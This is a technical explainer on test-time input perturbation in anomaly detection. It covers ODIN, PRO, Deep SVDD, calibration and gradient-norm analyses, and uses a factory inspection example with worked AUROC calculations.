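# Input perturbation at test time in anomaly detection: why its effect depends on how the detector was trained

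## What an anomaly detector computes and how it is judged

Anomaly detection means finding inputs that do not fit the data a system treats as normal. In factory inspection, for example, a camera photographs every part on a line, and software must flag faults such as a cracked casting or a foreign component, including kinds of fault that nobody had photographed when engineers built the system. The software computes a single number for each photograph, called the anomaly score, and the line rejects the part if the score exceeds a threshold.

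Input perturbation changes each pixel of a photograph slightly, usually in the direction that lowers the photograph's anomaly score. The software does this to every photograph, whether the part is sound or faulty, and scores the altered copy instead of the original. This is meant to shift the scores of sound and faulty parts by different amounts, so that they end up further apart.

How the two groups respond depends on the formula behind the score, and the formula depends on how engineers trained the detector.

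### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

An anomaly detector gives each input x a score s(x), with higher values meaning more anomalous, and flags x when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Many papers instead report a confidence that is high for normal inputs, which can be negated to give an anomaly score. A lower τ catches more faulty parts but also rejects more good ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists the choice of threshold among the field's challenges. Researchers who compare detectors mostly avoid this choice by using metrics that either sweep over all thresholds or set one by a rule.

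AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged at every possible threshold τ. It equals the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

On a small test set, one can compute the AUROC by counting pairs of one normal and one faulty part. Suppose two normal parts score 1.0 and 2.0, and two faulty parts score 1.8 and 2.9. The faulty part at 2.9 outscores both normal parts, and the one at 1.8 outscores only the normal part at 1.0. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because only the order matters, raising 2.9 to 290 would not change the AUROC. Raising 1.8 to 2.1 would increase it to 1.0, since both faulty parts would then outscore both normal parts.

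FPR95 is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. If 95 of 100 sound parts pass inspection and 12 of 40 faulty parts also pass, FPR95 is 30%.

FPR95 is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, so its meaning depends on which class is called positive. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the perturbation-based detection method ODIN, treats normal inputs as positive. Its FPR95 is the share of anomalies accepted as normal when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats anomalies as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies.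 The two figures measure different errors and are not comparable across papers.

### The score of each kind of detector

A classifier with several normal classes already contains a usable score. Suppose the line handles ten sorts of part and engineers train a network to tell them apart. For an input x the network computes one number per class, the logits f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

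pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Hendrycks and Gimpel, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), took the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, as a measure of how familiar an input is. The anomaly score is its negative:

s(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

This score is used because, in experiments, classifiers tend to assign a lower top probability to images unlike their training data. When the normal data are a classifier's own training classes, as here, researchers call the task out-of-distribution detection. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) applies this score to an inspection problem and includes ODIN among its baselines.

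A detector can have nearly the same AUROC on two kinds of anomaly but very different FPR95. Liang and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The AUROC was 0.830 for cropped photographs from another collection and 0.832 for uniform random noise, but FPR95 was 67.8% for the photographs and 88.3% for the noise. The two measures can differ this way because FPR95 counts the anomalies that score above a single threshold, the one that 95% of normal inputs pass, while AUROC averages over all thresholds.

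Outlier exposure adds a large set of unrelated data, labelled as anomalous, to the training data. These outliers need not resemble the anomalies that turn up later. For their CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 million small web images, after removing every picture that also appears in CIFAR. The classifiers keep the same classes, but an extra term in the training loss pushes the class probabilities on outliers towards equality. This lowers the top probability on such images, and the score is still −maxᵢ pᵢ(x).

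Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, used outlier exposure in a plainer design, a binary network that separates normal data from outliers. The network turns x into a list of features φ(x), a linear layer reduces the features to one number, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns that number into a probability. Their label for normal data is 1, so the anomaly score is the complement of the output:

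s(x) = 1 − σ(w·φ(x) + b)

Detectors of these kinds count as supervised, because their training uses labels: several normal classes, examples marked as anomalous, or both.

One-class detectors have neither kind of label, only normal data. Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, comes from Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*. Training adjusts a network φ so that normal inputs land close to a centre c in feature space, by minimising their average squared distance from it. The anomaly score of a new input is its own squared distance:

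s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

A common choice for c, described in *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), is the network's mean output on the training data before training begins. Some versions also fit a radius R. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) measures the score relative to that radius, so a positive value means that the input lies outside the sphere. Subtracting this constant sets the threshold at zero without changing how inputs are ranked. Salehi and colleagues note that after many training epochs, Deep SVDD can map every input, normal or anomalous, to a single point, which makes the score uninformative.

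The binary network and Deep SVDD also have differently shaped boundaries. The binary network's linear layer and sigmoid mark half of feature space as normal, and an input can move indefinitely far into that half while its anomaly score keeps falling. Deep SVDD encloses the normal data in a sphere, and the score is lowest at the centre. Ruff and colleagues' hypersphere classification trains on outliers, like the binary network, but scores by squared distance, like Deep SVDD. Comparing it with Deep SVDD nearly isolates the effect of the training data, because both use the same form of score.

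An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Writing x̂ for the rebuilt version, the anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

A network trained only on defect-free parts is expected to reconstruct those parts well and faulty ones badly, but neither always happens. Salehi and colleagues point out that a reconstruction shifted by one pixel but otherwise perfect still produces a large error.

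### Calibration, and why it usually leaves the ranking alone

Some anomaly scores, such as a squared distance of 7, are not probabilities, and even a network output between 0 and 1 may not match how often the network is right. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, gives the standard definition: among all inputs to which a calibrated binary classifier assigns 0.8, about 80% belong to the positive class. Post-hoc calibration aims at this by fitting a function to a finished model's outputs on held-out labelled data, without changing the model. For an anomaly detector, these data must include some anomalies, so calibrating a one-class detector this way requires anomalies even though training it did not.

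Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits by one number T before the softmax:

pᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

Values of T above 1 flatten the probabilities. Guo and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), found temperature scaling the simplest of the calibration methods they compared and often the most effective. Calibration uses the T that gives the held-out labels the highest likelihood. ODIN uses the same formula, but Liang and colleagues chose T, from values up to 1,000, by how well the resulting score separated normal from anomalous images, so having a temperature does not by itself make an ODIN detector calibrated.

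Platt scaling takes any score s and fits two numbers, α and β:

g(s) = σ(αs + β)

Beta calibration takes a score p that already lies between 0 and 1 and fits three, with a and b at least zero:

g(p) = σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c)

Beta calibration leaves p unchanged when a = b = 1 and c = 0. Platt scaling applied directly to probabilities cannot do this, as *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) observes, so it distorts scores that were already well calibrated. When a = b, Beta calibration becomes Platt scaling of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

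Applying a strictly increasing function to a single score leaves AUROC unchanged because it preserves the order of the scores. For example, Platt scaling with α = 2 and β = −4 changes the normal scores of the four parts from before from 1.0 and 2.0 to 0.12 and 0.50, and the faulty scores from 1.8 and 2.9 to 0.40 and 0.86. The faulty part still scores higher in three of the four normal-faulty pairs. FPR95 is also unchanged, since the 95% threshold moves with the scores. Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever α is positive, and Beta calibration whenever a and b are not both zero. Isotonic regression, a popular alternative, is less safe because it fits a step function, which gives equal scores to inputs on the same step. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, warns that it can disrupt rankings when the calibration set is small.

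Measured results can look like exceptions. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) calibrated 21 classifiers on tabular data. AUROC rose by 0.062% on average after Beta calibration and fell by less than a percentage point after the other methods, including Platt scaling. But they took the calibration data out of the training data, so the calibrated classifiers were trained on less data, and they acknowledge that the effect of this is hard to separate from the effect of calibration itself.

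Temperature scaling with three or more classes is an exception because it acts on all the logits together rather than on a single score. Suppose input A has logits 10, 9 and 0, and input B has logits 4, 2 and 2. At T = 1, their maximum softmax probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so A is more anomalous. At T = 10, they are 0.44 and 0.38, so B is more anomalous. ODIN's temperature can therefore change the AUROC without any perturbation, and if an experiment introduces both at once, we cannot tell which one caused the gain.

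### The gradient step

The gradient of a score with respect to the input, ∇ₓs(x), lists how fast the score changes as each input value increases, with the network's weights held fixed. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the gradient has 3,072 entries. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes weight updates during training, can also compute this gradient.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used such a gradient to make classifiers fail. Their fast gradient sign method takes the training loss J, which is large when the network gives the true label y a low probability, and moves every input value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

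x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so no input value changes by more than ε, the step size. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small change can have a large effect. If the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts its output by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.004, the output moves by about 1.2. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a much larger step of 0.25 gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

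ODIN reversed the step in 2017. Liang and colleagues name the fast gradient sign method as their inspiration, but they raise the classifier's top probability where the attack lowers the probability of the true label. In terms of the anomaly score, the ODIN step is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓs(x))

This needs no label, because ODIN uses the network's top-ranked class instead. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted attack, which drives an input towards a label the attacker chooses, as one step of gradient descent on the loss for that label. ODIN's step also descends such a loss, with that top class as the target. ODIN uses the altered image only for detection. If it passes as normal, the classifier labels the original image.

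The formula can be applied to any detector with a differentiable score, including Deep SVDD and autoencoders, not only to those that use softmax. *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Images and Videos* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) groups ODIN with several later methods that also add a perturbation term to the input or its features. Liang and colleagues found that the step could affect normal images more strongly than anomalous ones, but this may not hold for other scores.

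### Two meanings of defence

Defending a factory with an inspection system can mean catching faults that nobody has tampered with, such as the scratch a worn tool leaves on a casting, or resisting a dishonest supplier who alters faulty parts, or photographs of them, so that they pass.

How well a detector catches accidental faults is a poor guide to how well it resists a supplier who wants a faulty part to pass. A supplier who knows the detector's gradient would subtract ε · sign(∇ₓs(x)) from the part's photograph, which is exactly the ODIN step. Input perturbation therefore applies the same change to every input, and it can help only if it lowers the scores of normal inputs more than those of anomalies. A serious test of resistance to the supplier uses an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, including the perturbation stage.

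Most of the evidence on input perturbation concerns anomalies that were not designed to fool a model. Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on photographs of scenes and objects from other datasets and on random noise. The 2018 Deep SVDD paper included adversarial examples of stop signs among its anomalies, but an image crafted to fool a traffic-sign classifier is much easier to detect than one crafted to fool the detector.

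## How a small gradient step changes the ranking of inputs

Input perturbation changes the AUROC only if it lowers some scores more than others, by enough that a sound part and a faulty one swap places in the ranking. How far a score falls depends mainly on the size of its gradient at that input.

### The first-order effect

If each input value xᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ, the score changes by roughly the sum of these changes times the slopes:

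s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ

The ODIN step sets δᵢ = −ε · sign(∂s/∂xᵢ). A number times its own sign is its absolute value, so every input value contributes a decrease of ε|∂s/∂xᵢ|, and

s(x′) ≈ s(x) − ε · ‖∇ₓs(x)‖₁

The L1 norm, ‖·‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of all entries.

Now take an anomaly a and a normal input n, and write G(x) for the gradient norm ‖∇ₓs(x)‖₁. The step changes the gap between their scores from s(a) − s(n) to

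s(a) − s(n) + ε · (G(n) − G(a))

A positive gap means the pair is in the right order. The step corrects a wrongly ordered pair only if G(n) exceeds G(a) by more than (s(n) − s(a))/ε, and it spoils a correctly ordered pair only if G(a) exceeds G(n) by more than (s(a) − s(n))/ε. AUROC therefore rises only if the step corrects more pairs than it spoils. This requires that normal inputs tend to have larger gradients than anomalies with similar scores.

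The four parts from the factory example had an AUROC of 0.75, because the sound part at 2.0 outscored the faulty part at 1.8. Here are their scores after a step of 0.04, for three sets of gradient norms:

| | Before the step | Sound 30, faulty 5 | All 30 | Sound 5, faulty 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound part 1 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sound part 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Faulty part 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
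| Faulty part 2 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The same step can therefore produce a perfect detector, do nothing, or leave a detector worse than chance. In the favourable case the norms differ by 25 and the misordered scores by 0.2, so any step above 0.2/25 = 0.008 is enough. (These steps are large, to keep the arithmetic readable: Liang and colleagues searched between 0 and 0.004.)

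A higher average gradient norm among sound parts does not guarantee a better ranking. Suppose the sound part at 1.0 has a norm of 55 and the one at 2.0 a norm of 5, while both faulty parts have a norm of 5. The averages are still 30 and 5, but the sound part with the large gradient already ranked below both faulty parts. The sound part at 2.0 falls to 1.8 and the faulty part at 1.8 falls to 1.6, so they remain in the wrong order and AUROC stays at 0.75.

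Suppose the gradient norm G depended only on the score s, so that G = h(s). The step would then turn each score s into s − εh(s). For a small enough ε, this is still an increasing function of s, so no pair of inputs would swap order, however much the average norms of normal inputs and anomalies differed. The effect of a small step on the ranking therefore depends on whether normal inputs have larger gradient norms than anomalies with the same score.

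### ODIN's own analysis

Liang and colleagues explain both parts of ODIN with Taylor expansions, which approximate a function by its value and slopes at one point. They begin with temperature. With N classes and top-ranked class ŷ, the maximum softmax probability at a large temperature T is approximately

S ≈ 1 / (N − (N − 1)(U₁/T − U₂/2T²))

U₁ is the average difference between the top logit and each of the other logits, and U₂ is the average of the squared differences. S increases with U₁ and decreases with U₂.

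In a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, normal images had larger U₁ than anomalous ones, which helps detection. But among images with similar U₁, the normal ones also had larger U₂, which hurts detection. This is probably because some pairs of normal classes are more alike than others. For a photograph of a dog, the logit for cat was close to the largest and the logit for truck was far below it, whereas for an anomalous image the logits below the largest were close together. Raising T shrinks the U₂ term faster than the U₁ term. In the limit the ranking depends only on U₁, which is why Liang and colleagues saw little change beyond T = 100.

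In the earlier example, input A has logits 10, 9 and 0. Its top logit leads the others by 1 and 10, so U₁ is 5.5 and U₂ is 50.5. Input B has logits 4, 2 and 2, so U₁ is 2 and U₂ is 4. A's larger U₂ makes it look more anomalous than B at a low temperature, but at a high temperature U₁ matters more and A looks less anomalous.

For the perturbation, Liang and colleagues expand the logarithm of the top probability:

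log S(x′) ≈ log S(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x)‖₁

The expansion in "Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks" is the first-order result above, with s = −log S as the anomaly score. The paper reports that too large an ε lowers performance, and suggests that the expansion's higher-order terms, which involve the score's curvature, are then no longer negligible. A large step can also change which class ranks first, which the formula does not account for.

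Temperature affects the perturbation as well, because it changes the direction of the step. The gradient of the log-probability is a weighted sum over the losing classes:

∇ₓ log p_ŷ(x; T) = (1/T) Σⱼ pⱼ(x; T) · ∇ₓ(f_ŷ(x) − fⱼ(x))

Each term points in the direction that increases the lead over one rival class, weighted by that class's probability. For input A at T = 1, the second class has about 8,100 times the weight of the third, so the step depends almost entirely on the lead over the second class. At T = 10, the ratio is only 2.5. Suppose brightening a pixel by one unit increases the lead over the second class by 1 and reduces the lead over the third by 3. ODIN brightens this pixel at T = 1 and darkens it at T = 10.

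At T = 1,000 the weights are nearly equal, so the step increases the average lead U₁. With two classes, temperature changes only the length of the gradient, because there is only one rival. It therefore does not change the sign step, which does not depend on length.

### Deep SVDD

Write r for an input's distance from the centre c in feature space, so that Deep SVDD's anomaly score is s = r². The gradient of the score is then

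∇ₓs = 2r · ∇ₓr

Since 2r is positive away from the centre, the gradients of s and r have the same signs, so the step is the same for both. To first order, this step changes the distance from r to r − εk, where k = ‖∇ₓr‖₁.

If the gradient norm of the distance, k, is similar for all inputs, every distance shrinks by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same. For example, with k = 5 and ε = 0.04, each distance falls by 0.2. A normal input at distance 1.0 moves to 0.8, and an anomaly at 1.5 moves to 1.3. Their squared distances fall from 1.00 to 0.64 and from 2.25 to 1.69. The anomaly's score drops by more because the gradient norm of the squared distance, 2rk, grows with the distance r, but the anomaly started higher and still ranks above the normal input. Someone comparing average gradients of the squared distance would wrongly conclude that the step harms this detector.

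Very close to the centre the first-order formula fails, because a distance cannot go below zero. In the same example, a normal input at distance 0.05 needs only a quarter of the step to reach the centre and travels on to 0.15 on the other side. An anomaly at 0.30 moves to 0.10 and now has the lower score. The movement is also rarely straight towards the centre. If the network is roughly linear over the step, and the features move sideways by εq while they move inwards by εk, the new squared distance is

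s(x′) = (r − εk)² + ε²q²

The sideways part adds to the score, and it can reorder inputs if q varies between them.

Deep SVDD gains from a small step only if k is larger for normal inputs than for anomalies at the same distance. Its training objective gives no direct reason to expect this. The loss pulls all normal inputs towards one point, which favours features that vary little from one normal input to the next. If that also makes the features flat around each normal input, k is smaller for normal inputs, and the step would lower AUROC. In the extreme case where every input maps to c, the gradient is zero everywhere and the step leaves every input unchanged.

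### Calibrating the final score leaves the step unchanged

Post-hoc calibration replaces a score s(x) with g(s(x)). Suppose g is differentiable and has a positive slope everywhere. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ g(s(x)) = g′(s(x)) · ∇ₓs(x)

Calibrating the score s with an increasing function g multiplies its gradient by g′(s(x)), which is one positive number for the whole image. This changes the length of the gradient but not the sign of any entry, so the sign step produces the same altered image x′ with or without calibration. The final scores are g(s(x′)) instead of s(x′), but the altered images keep the same order because g is increasing. AUROC and FPR95 after perturbation are therefore identical. This holds for any step size and for a sequence of sign steps, because the argument uses no Taylor approximation.

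When Platt scaling and Beta calibration are strictly increasing, their slope is positive, so the result covers both. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023), a paper on recalibrating as data arrive, treats the monotonicity of Platt scaling as a limitation, since a monotonic function cannot correct a wrong ranking.

In the factory example, Platt scaling with α = 2 and β = −4 multiplies the gradient norm by 0.21 for the sound part scored 1.0 and by 0.50 for the sound part scored 2.0, so their norms of 30 become about 6 and 15. The altered photographs are the same as before. In the favourable case, their calibrated scores are 0.01 and 0.08 for the sound parts and 0.31 and 0.80 for the faulty ones, so AUROC is again 1.0. Calibration changed every gradient norm but not the AUROC, which is another reason to compare norms only between inputs with equal scores.

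The sigmoid at the end of a binary supervised detector is also strictly increasing, so the only slope that affects the ranking after a sign step is the slope of the logit, the sigmoid's input.

### When calibration can change the result

An experiment that finds a different AUROC after calibration must have broken one of the proof's conditions.

Some methods move the input by a multiple of the raw gradient instead of its sign. The factor g′ then scales the step. With the Platt scaling above, the factor is 0.50 for a part with a score of 2.0 and 0.21 for a part with a score of 1.0, so if the original gradients are equal in length, the first part's photograph changes 2.4 times as much as the second's. Dividing each gradient by its own length before stepping removes this difference.

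Calibration can also reverse the step if its direction depends on the predicted label. Suppose a binary detector moves each input towards the label it predicts, normal or anomalous. An input with a 0.6 probability of being anomalous moves towards "anomalous". Beta calibration with a = b = 1 and c = −0.81 lowers that probability to 0.4, so the same input moves towards "normal". Unmodified ODIN works this way on a two-class detector because it moves the input to raise the larger of the two probabilities.

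Numerical saturation occurs when rounding makes the computed slope zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its argument exceeds about 17, so the gradient is zero and the input does not move. Isotonic regression has the same problem even in exact arithmetic, because its slope is zero except at the jumps. Computing the gradient from the uncalibrated score avoids the problem in both cases.

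Many inspection systems compute a local score for each patch of the photograph and pool these into one. If engineers calibrate the patch scores before adding them, calibration multiplies each patch's gradient by its own factor. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises one patch's score, currently 2.0, with slope 1 and lowers another's, currently 5.0, with slope 2. The uncalibrated sum then falls as the pixel brightens. With the same Platt scaling for both patches, the factor is 0.50 for the first and only 0.005 for the second, so the calibrated sum rises and the step at that pixel reverses direction. Adding calibrated scores can also change the ranking of inputs without any perturbation. Pooling by the maximum avoids these problems because the patch with the highest score still has the highest score after calibration.

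The experimental procedure can also affect the comparison. If researchers retrain the detector, for instance after moving some training data into a calibration set, the score s becomes a different function with different slopes. If they choose a new ε after calibration, they compare two step sizes as well as two detectors. A search that maximises AUROC on the same held-out data would pick the same ε both times, but a search that minimises an error in the probabilities, or uses other data, may pick a different one.

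### The hypothesis that labels shape the slopes

Calibrating a finished detector cannot make its score steeper at normal inputs than at anomalies with the same score, so any such difference must come from training. One hypothesis is that labels create it. A classifier's logits must change quickly between normal classes, so training makes them steep where normal data lie. Labels don't determine the slope far from the training data. Training on labeled anomalies also influences the slopes around anomalies to some extent. A one-class detector is trained without class labels or labeled anomalies.

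This is only a hypothesis, and labels can also have the opposite effect. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) analyses adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images altered to raise its loss. Suppose that the highest loss within ε of a normal image is below E on average. Then the lowest top probability within ε of a normal image is above exp(−E) on average, which is 0.82 if E is 0.2. This follows because the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and the proof assumes that the correct class is the top one. The bound does not cover anomalies, but around normal images the labels help to make the top probability flatter, so a step in ODIN's direction would change it less.

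A direct test of whether labels affect gradient norms would be to train the same network with and without labels and compare the norms at matched ranks. Deep SVDD and hypersphere classification would be a suitable pair. The measurements that follow come mostly from classifiers with several normal classes, so they show the gradient norms of such classifiers but not whether the labels caused them.

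### Measured gradients with respect to the input

Liang and colleagues measured ‖∇ₓ log S‖₁ on their CIFAR-10 DenseNet at T = 1,000 and found that it tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 test images than for most of the anomalous sets. Normal images also tended to have larger norms than anomalous images with the same softmax score, both at T = 1,000 and at T = 1. The second comparison is stronger evidence because it holds the score fixed.

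When they tuned ε separately for each set of anomalies, the best value for cropped scene photographs from the LSUN collection was zero on all three of their CIFAR-10 networks. On networks of the same three designs trained on CIFAR-100, it was 0.0038, almost the top of the range they searched. The anomalies were the same, so the difference must come from the classifier and the normal images it learned from.

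Chen and colleagues report the opposite pattern. They define an input's sensitivity as the largest change in its score that any perturbation of at most ε can cause, and claim that it is larger on average for anomalies. On a CIFAR-10 classifier that they describe as adversarially trained, a single gradient step shifted the top probability of anomalies more than that of normal images. Their method, called PRO, therefore moves inputs in the direction that *raises* the anomaly score:

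x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓs(x))

In the harmful case of the factory example, the gradient norms are 5 for sound parts and 30 for faulty ones. A step of 0.04 in this direction raises the scores of the sound parts to 1.2 and 2.2 and those of the faulty parts to 3.0 and 4.1. AUROC becomes 1.0, compared with 0.25 for ODIN's direction.

To first order, a step up and a step down change a score by the same amount, so the two papers' findings cannot both hold for the same classifier, score and anomalies. The papers use different classifiers, though, and measure different things. Chen and colleagues plot shifts in the top probability, which changes little when it is already close to 1, as it is for many normal images. They also compare whole groups rather than images with equal scores, and the Deep SVDD example shows that a difference between groups need not change any ranks. Liang and colleagues' main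 measurement is on a logarithmic scale at T = 1,000, where ten-class probabilities all lie near 0.1, too far below 1 for that limit to matter.

Chen and colleagues also found that, with a step of 0.001, normal images shifted least on a CIFAR-10 classifier and more on classifiers with more classes. They use this to explain why PRO helps less on large problems. The pattern also fits the larger steps that Liang and colleagues' tuning selected for CIFAR-100, although neither group isolated the number of classes as the cause.

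On benchmarks where ODIN does worse than the plain softmax score, Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to anomalies that resemble the training data. The gradient step raises the classifier's confidence in those images, while its confidence in normal images is already high and barely changes. This difference would lower AUROC only where the step raises an anomaly's confidence score above a normal image's, which is most likely for normal images that are hard to classify.

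The experiments also show that the first-order approximation can fail when the step is large, since many anomalies had a higher top probability after a step meant to lower it. PRO guards against this by taking several steps and keeping the lowest confidence found along the way, including the original image's.

Models that estimate the probability density of the data give another reason to expect the score to be steep around anomalies. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) considers inputs that have a high density but lie outside the region where most of the data fall. The density around such an input should change rapidly, so the gradient of the log-density should be larger there than for typical data. If the anomaly score is the negative log-density, this would make ODIN's direction harmful, because these anomalies already have low scores and the step would lower them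 further. The expectation was not met consistently across models. In models whose density has an exact formula, gradient size was an unreliable way to detect anomalies, and so was the density itself.

### Gradients with respect to features and weights

Several papers on anomaly detection take the gradient of the score with respect to something other than the input. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the features just before the output. It compares 1,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1,000 photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, using a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. A few features accounted for more of the gradient's total size on the iNaturalist images than on the ImageNet images.

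If pixel gradients behaved the same way, ODIN would benefit, because gradients of the same Euclidean length have a larger L1 norm when they are more spread out. A gradient of Euclidean length 1 has an L1 norm of about 45 when it is spread evenly over 2,048 entries and 10 when it is spread evenly over 100. But the pattern in the feature gradients may not hold for pixel gradients. If the features feed directly into a linear output layer, as they do in a standard ResNet-50, the feature gradient is the list of weights for the predicted class. It would then be identical for every image assigned to that class, and the two groups' feature gradients could differ only because of which classes their images were assigned to.

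Weight gradients measure how the loss would change if the network's weights changed while the image stayed fixed. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) uses the size of these gradients as a score, without altering the image. Its method, GradNorm, measures how far the class probabilities are from equal and takes the gradient of that quantity with respect to the last layer's weights. The gradient's norm was larger for normal images than for anomalies, so its negative serves as an anomaly score.

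For the last layer, the norm has a simple formula. Write h for the features that enter the layer. At T = 1, the L1 norm is

‖h‖₁ · Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/N|

The first factor is the size of the features, and the second grows with the classifier's confidence. On ImageNet, averaged over four sets of anomalies, Huang and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.747 with the first factor alone, 0.817 with the second alone, and 0.863 with their product.

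The result depends heavily on the loss. When they replaced equal probabilities with the predicted class as the target, the norm became *smaller* for normal images. The formula shows why. The norm is now 2‖h‖₁(1 − p_ŷ), which is close to zero when the classifier is confident. This is the same loss that ODIN's step descends, and yet Liang and colleagues found its input gradient larger for normal images. The two results are compatible because the gradients contain different factors. If W is the last layer's weight matrix, J is the matrix of slopes of the features with respect to the pixels, and v is the slope of the loss with respect to the logits, then

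weight gradient = h vᵀ

input gradient = Jᵀ W v

Only v appears in both, so GradNorm's success is not evidence about J, where a difference in the steepness of the features would have to appear.

Even studies that use weight gradients disagree about whether anomalous inputs give larger or smaller gradients. According to *GradPCA* (2025), Lee and AlRegib found that anomalous or corrupted inputs often gave larger gradients, and argued that an unfamiliar image would require larger changes to a trained network. Huang and colleagues expected the opposite result, although both groups used the same target of equal probabilities.

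In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) doubt that weight gradients contribute anything of their own. They tested detectors on all six pairings of three small image collections, with one as normal data and another as anomalies. GradNorm averaged an AUROC of 0.906, while its confidence factor alone, which needs no gradient, averaged 0.935. This gap is small compared with the variation across pairings, which had a standard deviation of at least 0.06 for both.

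On ImageNet the features did matter, but the gradient was again unnecessary. Multiplying the size of the features by an energy score, a smooth version of the largest logit, gave 0.879, against 0.864 for GradNorm. Igoe and colleagues also tested Lee and AlRegib's explanation with a loss that included real training images, so that a low loss required features that work for more than one image. If gradients revealed missing features, including the deeper layers should have helped. Instead, AUROC fell from 0.925 with the last layer's gradient to 0.787 with the whole network's.

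Igoe and colleagues list ODIN among the methods that use gradients, but all the gradient scores in their experiments use weight gradients. Their simplification works because the last layer's weight gradient splits into a feature term and an output term that the network has already computed. It does not apply to ODIN's step, because an input gradient also contains J, which a single pass through the network does not provide.

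## Experiments on classifiers with several normal classes

Most measurements of input perturbation on classifiers trained to separate several normal classes come from ODIN and its successors. ODIN both raises the softmax temperature and perturbs the image, so a gain over the plain softmax score (the top probability at T = 1, with no perturbation) is not necessarily due to the perturbation.

### ODIN's procedure and the 2017 experiment

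ODIN needs a trained classifier, a temperature T, a step size ε and a threshold. It handles each test image as follows:

1. The classifier computes the logits of the original image, and the softmax at temperature T turns them into probabilities. Call the most probable class ŷ.
2. Backpropagation computes the gradient of log p_ŷ(x; T) with respect to the pixel values.
3. Every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that increases this log-probability.
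4. The classifier processes the altered image. The negative of its top probability at temperature T is the anomaly score.
5. If the score exceeds the threshold, ODIN flags the image. Otherwise the classifier labels the original image.

This takes two forward passes through the network and one backward pass, where the plain softmax score takes a single forward pass.

Liang and colleagues tested the procedure on a 100-layer DenseNet and two sizes of Wide ResNet, a design with fewer but wider layers. They trained each network separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The DenseNet misclassified 4.8% of CIFAR-10 test images and 22.4% of CIFAR-100 test images. The anomalies came from seven sets. Two contained photographs from the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, either cropped or shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Two contained LSUN scenes prepared in the same two ways, and one contained shrunken iSUN scenes.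 The last two contained Gaussian noise and uniform noise.

For each anomaly set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images for tuning. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 evenly spaced step sizes ε from 0 to 0.004, kept the pair with the lowest FPR95, and tested it on the remaining images. Each detector was therefore tuned on examples of the same anomalies used to test it. This mattered little for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, because six of the seven sets led to the same ε, 0.0014, while cropped LSUN scenes led to an ε of zero.

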